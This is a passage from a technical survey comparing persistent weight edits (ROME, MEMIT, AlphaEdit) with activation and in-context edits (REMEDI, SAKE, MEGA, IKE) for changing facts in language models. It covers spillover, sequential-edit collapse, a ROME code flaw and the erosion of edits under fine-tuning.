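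The problem is still open. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to extend edits, calls logical generalisation the most challenging category. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes generalisation as "far from satisfactory" and argues that the edit data alone can't determine how a model should behave on complex tasks. Many possible edited models would give the same answer to the edited prompt but different answers to questions that depend on it.

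*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that, after further training on an updated fact, a model may give the new answer when asked for it but accept both the old and new answers as correct when asked to verify them. This experiment used fine-tuning, so results with ROME might differ.

The Othello error count also tests consequences, because it counts every move that should change with the flipped disc but doesn't. The average of 0.12 errors means that nearly all of these consequences followed, at least within one position. Consequences for later turns, such as which discs a player could capture two moves from now, remain untested.

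Board edits probably do better here because the network works out the legal moves from the board each time. If an edit changes the network's representation of the board before that calculation, the legal moves follow from the edited board. A language model may instead have learned Lionel Messi's team and his league as two separate facts, so changing one need not change the other. Cohen and colleagues' results on popularity fit this explanation. With ROME on GPT-J, 53.8% of the logical implications held for random facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which the model has presumably read much more about. The difference between board edits and fact edits would remain even if the fact edit lasted for only one prompt.

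### Spillover beyond the neighbourhood score

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test subjects similar to the edited one in isolation. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) puts the edited statement before each prompt. For example, a question about Montesquieu's native language follows the false claim that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English.

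| Model | Neighbourhood score (%) | With the edited statement in front (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The false statement causes errors even in the unedited models, but ROME's deficit relative to the unedited GPT-2 XL grows from 2 points to 38. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such effects "loud facts". For example, after an edit that placed the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre led the model to output that Obama was born in Rome.

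The edit is triggered correctly here, since Darrieux's name is in the prompt. The harm comes when attention carries the edit's effect on to a question about someone else. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), as its title suggests, looks for the cause of such failures in attention. A single-context edit that replaced the MLP's output at Darrieux's name in this one prompt would send much the same signal forward, so it should cause much of the same damage, even though it wouldn't persist afterwards.

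Other questions about the edited subject are another weak point, because they trigger the edit just as strongly. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) measured this for single MEMIT edits on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The score for neighbouring subjects fell only from 78.7% to 77.4%, but the score for other relations of the edited subject fell from 100% to 61.3%.

The paper's own method, RETS, takes the relation into account and raised that score to 79.3%, but it lowered the score for neighbouring subjects to 68.7%. Its paraphrase score was 71.5%, compared with 79.5% for MEMIT. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) raises a similar concern that edits to several facts about one subject may disturb each other.

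The neighbourhood score also doesn't register a switch to some third answer. Liu and colleagues therefore checked whether the most probable next token was still the same as before the edit. They wrote 2,000 facts into Llama 3 in one MEMIT batch and varied $\lambda$, the setting that protects old outputs:

| $\lambda$ | Neighbourhood score (%) | Same most probable token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 |
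| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 |

At the usual setting, the neighbourhood score drops by less than two points, but the top token changes on nearly a quarter of the prompts. Counting changed top tokens probably overstates the harm, because a model that starts its answer with "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts" hasn't lost any knowledge. Still, the neighbourhood score is clearly too coarse to show that an edit doesn't affect the model's answers to other prompts.

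A board edit can't spill over into other games, but researchers can check whether it damages other squares in the edited position, which are the natural counterpart of the subject's other relations. The Othello error count partly measures this, since a disturbed square elsewhere can make the model treat the wrong moves as legal. For chess, probing every square before and after the edit and averaging over many positions would be more informative than Karvonen's single example. To test spillover between games, researchers would first have to make the board edit persistent and give it a trigger.

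### Poor methods or persistence

Some of these failures may be due more to ROME and MEMIT than to persistent editing in general. Liu and colleagues compared ten persistent editors on the same 2,000 facts, and the results varied widely. PMET, the MEMIT variant, had a higher paraphrase score than MEMIT (92.3% against 80.3%) but preserved the top token less often (61.2% against 76.8%), which looks like the expected tradeoff between the two measures. But EMMET beat AlphaEdit on both, so AlphaEdit's lower scores weren't an unavoidable result of making the edit persistent.

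Better triggers also improve editing results. Yan and colleagues trained a small added module to produce keys that stay similar across rewordings, with a gate that controls at which tokens the edit acts. The edits were as persistent as before, but success on the rewording and context tests rose by up to 66.4 percentage points, while locality, their measure of unchanged knowledge, shifted by less than 1.6 points.

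Cao and colleagues went further and left the weights alone. Their method, MEGA, alters activations in the middle and later layers whenever a scope detector, borrowed from SAKE, decides that a prompt concerns the edited fact. It is a persistent edit made in activations. They tested it against ROME on 120 edits from CounterFact and 120 from RippleEdits:

| Test | ROME, GPT-2 XL (%) | MEGA, GPT-2 XL (%) | ROME, Llama 2 (%) | MEGA, Llama 2 (%) |
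|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 80 | 93 | 81 | 91 |
| Unrelated facts preserved | 86 | 87 | 91 | 89 |
| First doubt test | 36 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| Second doubt test | 7 | 100 | 41 | 97 |
| Facts about the new object | 22 | 28 | 20 | 7 |
| Subject described indirectly | 0 | 45 | 4 | 25 |
| Other relations preserved | 27 | 32 | 53 | 33 |

A persistent edit can therefore withstand doubt almost perfectly. These results are a best case for MEGA, because Cao and colleagues report the best layer range for each benchmark and model. MEGA was still weak on consequences and on other relations of the subject, where it did worse than ROME on Llama 2.

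A separate detector must recognise the right inputs too, and it can make mistakes. SERAC's classifier handled 97.9% of ordinary rewordings in Ma and colleagues' test but missed almost every fill-in-the-blank question, so the edit was not applied to those. WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, preserved the top token on 97.7% of Liu and colleagues' prompts, but its efficacy was only 18.0%. An experimenter could avoid such errors with fact edits, as with board edits, by switching the edits on only for chosen prompts. That would prevent spillover into all other prompts, but the model could still say that Obama was born in Rome whenever a chosen prompt mentioned the Louvre first.

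## What accumulates when edits stay in the model

Every failure described so far can happen with a single edit. Other problems appear only when edits stay in the model while someone adds more or continues to train it.

### One edit on top of another

In sequential editing, the experimenter makes an edit, keeps it, and computes the next one on the changed weights. If ROME makes all its edits in one matrix, the output for a key $k$ after $T$ edits is

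$$W_T k = W_0 k + \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\, g_t(k), \qquad d_t = v_t^* - W_{t-1}k_t^*$$

where $g_t$ is the trigger of edit $t$ and $d_t$ is the change that this edit had to make to the matrix as it then stood. Most terms are small for most keys, but every edit adds one. If the changes point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the total grows roughly with the square root of $T$. If they share a direction, it grows in proportion to $T$.

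Subjects edited earlier also receive these pushes. In the two-entry example, if ROME first edits the subject with key (1, 0) and then its neighbour with key (0.8, 0.6), the neighbour's trigger has a value of 0.96 at the first subject's key. The first subject therefore receives 96% of the change meant for the neighbour. ROME's formula limits the average disturbance to ordinary text but has no term for facts edited earlier. A batch method such as EMMET avoids this conflict by fitting both subjects at once.

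### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, followed this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject edited twice, and inserted the facts one by one. As they went, they tested the models on new edits, earlier edits, and four language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

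With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily and the model slowly lost earlier edits. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, a single edit caused the model to lose almost all earlier edits and its scores on the language tasks to drop to zero. Further edits also began to fail. After this collapse, GPT-J repeated "CBS" dozens of times when prompted to continue a sentence about the network that aired a talk show.

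With MEMIT, also applied one fact at a time, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits and GPT-2 XL after about 4,000, later than with ROME. Until then, the models lost only about a third as many earlier edits as they did with ROME.

Gupta and colleagues then applied each edit that had triggered a collapse to a fresh model. With ROME, that single edit was enough to ruin the model, so accumulation did not cause the sudden collapse, although sequential editing revealed it. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. With MEMIT, the same test did no such harm, so its collapse did depend on the earlier edits. When an experimenter restores the weights after each edit, a ruinous edit spoils only the results on its own few prompts and hardly changes the average.

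### A flaw in ROME's code

The cause turned out to be a discrepancy between ROME's formula and its code. The formula uses the averaged key $k^*$ throughout. As Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME*, the code replaced it in two places with $k^o$, the key from the edited prompt without any random text in front:

$$\Delta = (v^* - W k^o)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^o}$$

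They blame the mixture of keys but don't explain why it is so harmful. The likely reason is the denominator. With $k^*$ in both places, it is always positive. With two different keys, it can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. In the two-entry example, if $k^*$ is (1, 0) and $k^o$ is (0.55, 1), the denominator shrinks to a twentieth of its proper size. Yet the faulty formula still returns exactly $v^*$ for $k^o$, the key that the edited prompt produces, so an edit could pass the efficacy test and still wreck the model.

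*Rebuilding ROME* also comes close to a direct measurement of what accumulation costs. It reports results for the same 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, first with each edit made separately and then with all of them made in sequence:

| Version of ROME | Efficacy, separate to sequential (%) | Paraphrase score (%) | Neighbourhood score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 99.92 to 62.43 | 96.29 to 59.12 | 75.80 to 52.05 |
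| $k^*$ throughout | 99.74 to 97.92 | 99.09 to 96.23 | 80.62 to 59.52 |
| $k^o$ throughout | 99.90 to 99.94 | 97.04 to 94.05 | 80.00 to 52.57 |

Using either key consistently prevents the sudden collapse and preserves most of the edits, but the neighbours' scores fall much further. These scores compare two answers, so choosing at random would give about 50%. The unedited GPT-J scored 83.0% in Meng and colleagues' test, so a separate edit with the corrected code lowers the score by two or three points and accumulation lowers it by another 21. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their fix does not prevent this slower decline.

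Correcting the flaw also raised GPT-J's neighbourhood score for single edits by almost five points, so some of the spillover blamed on ROME came from the code. The same correction made almost no difference to single-edit scores in GPT-2 XL.

### Protecting stored keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict each update to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions in which these keys have practically no component. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only those directions. If they are truly empty, then

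$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the outputs for all the collected keys stay the same, however large the update is. A further term in the calculation discourages changes to the keys of facts edited earlier. For a single first edit, the trigger becomes

$$g(k) = \frac{k^{*\top}Pk}{1 + k^{*\top}Pk^*}$$

so a token receives a push only if its key and the subject's overlap in the unused directions. AlphaEdit's edits last exactly as long as MEMIT's, but they respond to different inputs.

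Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts in 20 successive batches of 100 and then tested the final model:

| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase score (%) | Neighbourhood score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, unedited | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| Llama 3, ROME | 64.40 | 61.42 | 49.44 |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
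| GPT-J, ROME | 57.50 | 54.20 | 52.05 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |

MEMIT's neighbourhood score of 63.64% on GPT-J is lower than the 73.7% that Meng and colleagues measured after editing 10,000 facts in one batch. The test facts differ, but the gap suggests that repeated updates did more damage than the number of facts edited.

AlphaEdit is clearly better, and on six general language tasks it kept Llama 3 at its original level through 3,000 edits. Its protection is still incomplete, since Llama 3 lost more than 21 points on neighbours. One reason is that the directions it treats as empty are only approximately so. Fang and colleagues count eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that a finite sample of keys can only estimate which directions are empty. Each update therefore alters existing knowledge slightly,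 and these changes add up. *BetaEdit* (2026) proposes a correction, and in some of its tests on Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored zero on every measure while the corrected method still worked.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the original efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores to within about a percentage point. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance held for the first 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. Long runs of edits also harmed reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and the model's handling of requests it should refuse. Results on newer models were uneven. In the smallest Llama 3.2 model, 2,000 edits lowered the neighbourhood score from 85.12% to 59.97%.

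### Sequential edits that match a batch

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a harsher test, updating the model separately for each fact. On Llama 3, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked with 10,000. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in only 20 updates. A claim that a method "supports 3,000 sequential edits" is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size.

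They then derived a sequential method that, in principle, gives the same weights as one large batch. It calculates each fact's key $k$ and required change $r$ on the original model and keeps a running summary $A$ of the ordinary keys and all edited keys, including the new one. Let $\Delta$ be the total change to the matrix so far. With the weighting of new facts set to 1, the next edit replaces $\Delta$ with

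$$\Delta + (r - \Delta k)\,(A^{-1}k)^{\top}$$

The term $\Delta k$ is what earlier edits add to the output for the new subject. The method subtracts it so that the new edit supplies only what is missing, and $A$ makes the update account for previously inserted facts.

Their analysis gives an upper limit on the size of the weights. The limit grows linearly with the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, and logarithmically if it protects earlier keys as AlphaEdit does. It stays constant for the batch-equivalent method. These are worst-case limits, and they assume that the keys and required changes are bounded in size.

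When the method inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into Qwen3-8B one at a time, the share of edited prompts for which the new answer was the most probable fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The size of the weights in the first edited layer still grew by about a quarter between those two points, so it hadn't levelled off. Matching a batch edit exactly also requires treating the edited layers independently, which standard MEMIT doesn't do.

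Other recent work also reports long runs without collapse. *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, gives examples of early and recent edits that still work after 20,000 edits to Llama 3. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the stability of several methods to a shared normalisation step. Early edits can even make later ones more stable when this step is used, and removing it causes immediate collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that repeated updates distort the strongest directions of the weight matrix, on which general abilities depend, and that filtering out the interfering part of each update helps. Newer methods can therefore avoid collapse over runs that would have caused it with earlier methods, although edits can still be lost slowly.

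### Edits under later training

A persistent edit may also have to survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026), the conference version of a 2025 paper, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested whether edits survive in 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and training method. The table gives success rates for 1,000 edits to answers from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, before and after training on unrelated commonsense questions. LoRA and its variant DoRA train only small adapters, while full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

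| Model and editor | Before training (%) | After LoRA or DoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.5 to 85.3 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 81.7 to 84.7 | 98.98 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.5 to 45.2 | 81.22 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.5 to 55.1 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.0 to 46.5 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.5 to 51.5 | 24.36 |

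Full fine-tuning left the edits in GPT-J almost intact but removed most of those in Llama 2. AlphaEdit's edits were often the more fragile. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of how AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge, because training incurs no penalty for overwriting directions that this knowledge doesn't use. They don't test this explanation directly.

Training can also disable an edit without changing the edited matrices. In one experiment with AlphaEdit and 1,000 CounterFact facts, training only the unedited layers lowered efficacy from 100.00% to 60.30%. The edit was still in the weights, so training had presumably changed either the keys that reached it or how later layers used its output. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training selected layers removes more edits than training all layers, after which they report 90.55% efficacy. That comparison is doubtful,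 because their main results for the same model, editor and dataset show efficacy of only 52.4% to 56.9% after LoRA or DoRA training of all layers.

A model that loses an edit doesn't necessarily return to the old fact. After an edit changed Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, the fine-tuned model answered "London".

### Finding and removing an edit

Deliberately reversing an edit has a similar limit. Youssef and colleagues removed the strongest rank-one parts of an edited matrix, which deleted the new answer more reliably than it restored the old one. At the best recovery rate for Llama 3, the edited answer remained in only 6.45% of cases, but a fifth of the original next tokens did not return. In Qwen2.5, the edited answer remained in 24.52% of cases.

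The method identifies the inserted object by putting the edited matrix into the model, feeding in five fixed tokens that carry no information about the fact, and training the rest of one layer until the model outputs the object. After training on 600 edited matrices, it identified the object in at least 85% of cases involving kinds of fact that were absent from its training data. A board edit leaves no such evidence because it doesn't change the network's weights.

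A ROME edit is often easy to find because it stands out among the strongest parts of the matrix. If general abilities depend on those same parts, as the spectral study argues, that may also be why it is hard to stack many such edits in one model.

### Which scores belong in the comparison

In GPT-J, the corrected version of ROME has a neighbourhood score of 80.62% on 5,000 facts when each edit is removed before the next, and 59.52% on the same facts when the edits stay in the model. Karvonen tested board edits on 5,000 chess positions, starting each test from the same unedited network, so the comparable ROME score is 80.62%. The 59.52% score includes the effects of thousands of accumulated edits, which had no equivalent in the chess tests.

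The 59.52% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to keep a deployed model up to date, and the board experiments have no equivalent. MEMIT's scores for 10,000 facts in one batch are an intermediate case, because they include interference among many facts but not the effects of repeated updates or later training. Anyone who cites "ROME" or "MEMIT" in a comparison should therefore report how many edits the model contained, how many updates were used to make them, and whether any training followed.

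Interference doesn't always accumulate when edits persist. *Rebuilding ROME* notes that with SERAC, which keeps edits in a separate memory, it makes no difference whether edits arrive together or one after another. Interference arises when many edits share one matrix. Something similar could happen within a single Othello position if an experimenter changed one square after another, since all 64 squares share the same 512 numbers.

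## Both kinds of edit tested on the same facts

Karvonen's chess scores and ROME's CounterFact scores come from different networks doing different tasks. Some experiments avoid this problem by making activation edits and weight edits to the same facts in the same language model. REMEDI (representation mediation) is the closest of these to a board edit, because it changes one token in one prompt. The edits still differ in several ways at once:

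| Edit | What it changes | How long it lasts | What decides where it applies | Data behind one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One MLP matrix | Until someone restores the weights | Match with the subject's key | One fact, plus statistics from Wikipedia |
| REMEDI | One token's activation at one layer | One prompt | The experimenter | Training on 5,000 other facts |
| SAKE and MEGA | The last token's activation, at the final layer (SAKE) or a range of layers (MEGA) | As long as the stored map stays attached | Distance between the prompt and the edit's own prompts | Paraphrases of the prompt (100 in SAKE) |
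| GRACE | One layer's output at the prompt's last token | As long as the stored list stays attached | Distance to a stored activation | One corrected input |
| IKE | The prompt | As long as the text stays in the prompt | The model, guided by examples | 32 examples from a pool of other facts |

### An edit to one name in one prompt

In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas train REMEDI to turn a statement into a vector that they can add to a name. Suppose GPT-J should treat the footballer Megan Rapinoe as a tennis player. They run the model on a sentence that states the new fact and average the activations of the words that express it, which gives $h_{\text{attr}}$. Then they run the test prompt and replace the activation at the last token of her name, $h_{\text{entity}}$, with

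$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Hernandez and colleagues used the same matrix $W$ and vector $b$ for every fact, and found them by gradient descent through the frozen model on 5,000 CounterFact facts. The loss rewards the new answer, penalises the old one, and penalises changes to what the model predicts between the name and the answer. They tested the result on 5,000 other facts and compared it with four alternatives. One was to put the new fact in front of the prompt. Another was to replace the subject's name with that of something that really has the new attribute, such as Harrods for the Versace headquarters.

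| Method, GPT-J | Efficacy (%) | Neighbourhood | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in front | 80.2 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| Name replaced | 79.9 | 100.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |

REMEDI and ROME differ by only 1.8 points in efficacy, but each had an advantage. REMEDI learned from thousands of edits in the same format as the test, while ROME searches for each vector from scratch. ROME normally optimises its vector on the prompt used to score it, but REMEDI had to build its vector from a paraphrase. The 1.8-point difference is therefore little evidence of how weight edits compare with activation edits.

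The consistency score measures how closely the model's text about the subject resembles Wikipedia articles about things that have the new attribute. ROME scores 9.4 points higher than REMEDI. Persistence may be part of the reason, since ROME's edit acts again whenever the name comes up in the model's own text, while REMEDI changes a single mention. But ROME also scores higher than the baseline that replaces the subject's name with the name of something the model already has information about, which Hernandez and colleagues treat as a realistic upper bound, so ROME's text may focus too much on the new attribute.

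Essence compares the model's descriptions of the subject before and after the edit. REMEDI scores slightly lower than ROME on this metric, so an edit that applies to only one prompt can change the rest of a subject's description as much as a permanent edit can. For instance, after REMEDI changed Leonhard Euler's field from mathematics to opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice.

The Euler example could also count as a sensible consequence, since many opera composers were Italian. In a separate experiment, Hernandez and colleagues gave ordinary nouns new features, such as olives made of metal. With REMEDI, the probability of features that people associate with the new one rose by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 when the statement was only in the prompt. The probability of unrelated features rose by 0.2 points. They didn't run ROME on this task, so the experiment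 can't show whether the associations depend on where the edit applies or how long it lasts.

### Why REMEDI scores 100 on neighbours

To get the neighbourhood score, the experimenter asks GPT-J about other subjects without adding REMEDI's vector. The model is then unedited, as it is in other games after a board edit, so its predictions can't change. REMEDI would score 100.0 even if its edit turned every answer about Rapinoe into nonsense. Putting the fact in front of the prompt and replacing the name both score 100.0 for the same reason.

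The two halves of that column probably also use different scales. An unedited GPT-J assigns the correct answer the higher probability on only about 83% of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, so 100.0 must be the share of predictions that were unchanged, not the share that were correct. But ROME's 79.1 almost matches its ordinary neighbourhood score on GPT-J (78.9%), which includes errors that the unedited model also makes. If so, Hernandez and colleagues overstate the damage when they say ROME changes about 21% of related facts.

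In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) also tested GPT-J on CounterFact, but they left the new fact in front of the neighbourhood prompts. They also tested their own method (IKE) and a model with 175 billion weights (OPT). The margin is the average lead of the old, correct answer on neighbourhood prompts, in percentage points.

| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase score (%) | Neighbourhood score (%) | Neighbourhood margin |
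|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-J, new fact in front | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | −2.8 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 35.2 |
| OPT, unedited | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 | 8.4 |
| OPT, new fact in front | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 | −7.8 |
| OPT, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 | 45.5 |

This lets the experimenter score one edit both ways. GPT-J scores 83.2% on neighbours, the same as without the edit, if the experimenter removes the sentence before asking about them, and 37.9% if the sentence stays. The model, the facts and the edit are identical, so the whole 45-point loss comes from leaving the edit active on prompts it wasn't meant for. None of the other experiments isolates persistence as well.

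The loss from persistence varies, though. ROME also remains active on the neighbourhood prompts, but it loses less than five points because its trigger responds mainly to the subject's name. A sentence in front of every prompt has no such trigger. The format matters too, since GPT-J still scored 63% when Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited statement first.

### Edits written into the prompt

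IKE puts the new fact before every prompt and adds 32 worked examples. A retriever picks the examples most similar to the edit from about 19,900 other CounterFact records. Each example gives a new fact, a question and the right answer. Some show the model how to copy the new fact, and others show how to apply it when the question is reworded. A third group pairs a new fact with an unrelated question, whose answer should stay the same.

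With these examples, GPT-J's neighbourhood score rose from 37.9% to 77.0%. The new fact was in the same place for just as long, so the gain must come from the examples, which act as a trigger by showing the model when to ignore the fact. OPT was better at this and ended within two points of its unedited score.

Zheng and colleagues report that IKE gains 30 points over ROME in specificity, but this gain is in the margin (35.2 against 5.0). On the neighbourhood score, IKE is 1.5 points below ROME. Its large margin means that GPT-J favoured the old answers more strongly with the examples in its prompt than it did without any edit.

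IKE scores far worse on a stricter measure of specificity. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines specificity as giving the same output as the unedited model on unrelated queries, so any change counts against an edit, even a change from one wrong answer to another. Cao and colleagues measured specificity in this sense for IKE with 16 examples. It scored 17% on GPT-2 XL and 34% on Llama 2, while ROME scored 86% and 91%. The models and the number of examples differ from those in Zheng and colleagues' test, but putting long text before a question is likely to change the answer even when it doesn't make the new object more probable than the old one.

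Edits interfere with each other when they share a prompt, as well as when they share a weight matrix. *EVEDIT* (2024), a study of edits that describe whole events, found that in-context editing was the best method when the prompt held few edits but fell behind a fine-tuning method when it held 59.

An experimenter can also move a prompt edit into the weights through context distillation, which trains a model to give the same answers without the prompt as it gives with it. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) did this on CounterFact, with a prompt that contained the new fact, examples and explanations of when the fact applies. The distilled model matched the prompted model's paraphrase score and scored slightly lower on neighbours.

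The experiment compares text with weights as places for an edit, and finds little difference. It makes a temporary edit permanent, but it doesn't test the effect of duration. The original model had the prompt in front of the neighbourhood questions too, so both versions of the edit were active throughout testing.

### Facts that only the prompt supplies

CounterFact edits contradict something the model may have learned in training, whereas an Othello network can infer the board position only from the current list of moves. Hernandez and colleagues also ran a test closer to the Othello case. They gave the model one sentence from a biography that identified the person only by first name, and asked for the person's occupation. The model counted as correct if it ranked the right occupation first among 28.

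A permanent edit would be unsuitable here, because changing the weights to make the Anita in one text a lawyer would also affect every other Anita. REMEDI instead took its vector from the biography and added it to the model's representation of the name in that text.

| Model | Biography (%) | Biography and REMEDI (%) | Name only (%) | Name only and REMEDI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 55 | 71 | 5 | 66 |
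| GPT-2 XL | 7.9 | 8.4 | 1 | 27 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion weights) | 71 | 72 | 4 | 64 |

GPT-J often ignored the biography, and the edit corrected many of those errors, for a gain of 16 points. The other two models gained almost nothing. Llama 2 already made good use of the biography. GPT-2 XL made hardly any use of it, and its accuracy with REMEDI was much higher without the biography, even though the biography and the edit pointed to the same occupation. This may be because Hernandez and colleagues had trained REMEDI on prompts without biographies.

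The parallel with Othello is limited because REMEDI repeated what the text already implied, while a board edit has to override what the moves imply. A closer match would be to give Anita a lawyer's biography and then edit the model's representation of her to encode that she is a nurse.

### An activation edit that stays in force

*SAKE*, by Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, also changes activations, but its edit stays active for every prompt. The researchers have another language model write 100 paraphrases of the edited prompt. They run the model being edited on each paraphrase and record the final layer's activation at the last token. They then repeat this with an instruction before each paraphrase that leads the model to the new answer. A linear map, $m(h) = Ah + b$, transforms the first set of activations so that their average and spread match those of the second.

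For each new prompt, a detector measures the distance $d$ between a vector that summarises the prompt and the centre of the edit's own prompts. If $d$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$, the program replaces the activation $h$ with $m(h)$. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

Scialanga and colleagues tested 2,000 CounterFact facts, and Cao and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 120. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from the larger test and the second from the repeat.

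| Model and method | New answer on edited prompt (%) | Rewordings (%) | Unrelated facts preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.6 / 100 | 73.7 / 80 | 82.7 / 86 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 60.0 / 81 | 36.6 / 45 | 67.2 / 99 |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 97.0 / 99 | 84.9 / 85 | 84.5 / 83 |
| Llama 2, ROME | 100.0 / 100 | 68.2 / 81 | 93.5 / 91 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 74.4 / 100 | 55.1 / 83 | 74.4 / 94 |
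| Llama 2, SAKE | 97.7 / 98 | 82.0 / 83 | 85.6 / 84 |

In the larger test, SAKE beats ROME on rewordings by 11 and 14 points. In the repeat, its lead shrinks to 5 and 2 points, and ROME preserves more unrelated facts in both models. Both edits were active on every test prompt, so duration can't explain the differences in either direction. The results also don't show a clear advantage for editing activations over editing weights, because SAKE learned from 100 wordings of each fact and ROME learned from only one.

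MEMIT's results changed far more between the tests. Scialanga and colleagues made all of MEMIT's edits at once but reset the model after each edit with the other methods. Cao and colleagues reset the model after each MEMIT edit too, and on Llama 2 MEMIT's score for unrelated facts rose from 74.4% to 94%, ten points above SAKE's. The sample of facts also changed, but the first comparison evidently penalized MEMIT by testing it with thousands of edits in place and SAKE with only one.

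Scialanga and colleagues also varied $\epsilon$ on 150 edits. A wider threshold raised the score on rewordings and lowered the score on unrelated facts. This is ROME's trade-off again, although no weight changes. The detector catches every rewording and spares every neighbour only if

$$\max_{\text{rewordings}} d \;<\; \epsilon \;\le\; \min_{\text{neighbours}} d$$

Prompts about neighbours are an obvious risk for this detector, because they can match the edited prompt word for word except for the name.

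The results of an activation edit depend on its content as well as its trigger. Scialanga and colleagues replaced SAKE's map with a constant vector, the difference between the two averages, and kept the detector, layer and duration the same. The score on rewordings fell from 84.9% to 35.5% on GPT-2 XL and from 82.0% to 40.7% on Llama 2. Two activation edits can therefore differ by 49 points even when their persistence is the same.

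SAKE's results on logical consequences are harder to interpret. On popular facts from RippleEdits, Llama 2 answered 44.3% of questions about the new object correctly when edited with SAKE, compared with 27.5% with ROME. But Scialanga and colleagues had fitted the map using about 50 prompts about such consequences. In Cao and colleagues' repeat, SAKE scored 13% on this kind of question. Their own recipe used ten such prompts per edit, so if they fitted SAKE the same way, the smaller training set may account for much of the drop.

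Scialanga and colleagues tested whether extra prompts would also help a weight edit by giving MEMIT ten prompts about the consequences of each fact. MEMIT did worse than ROME on nearly every measure. The test may have been unfair to MEMIT, though. If the extra prompts name the same subject, their keys are almost identical, and a linear formula can't return ten different vectors for one key. SAKE avoids this conflict because it edits the last token of the prompt, where the activation also depends on the question.

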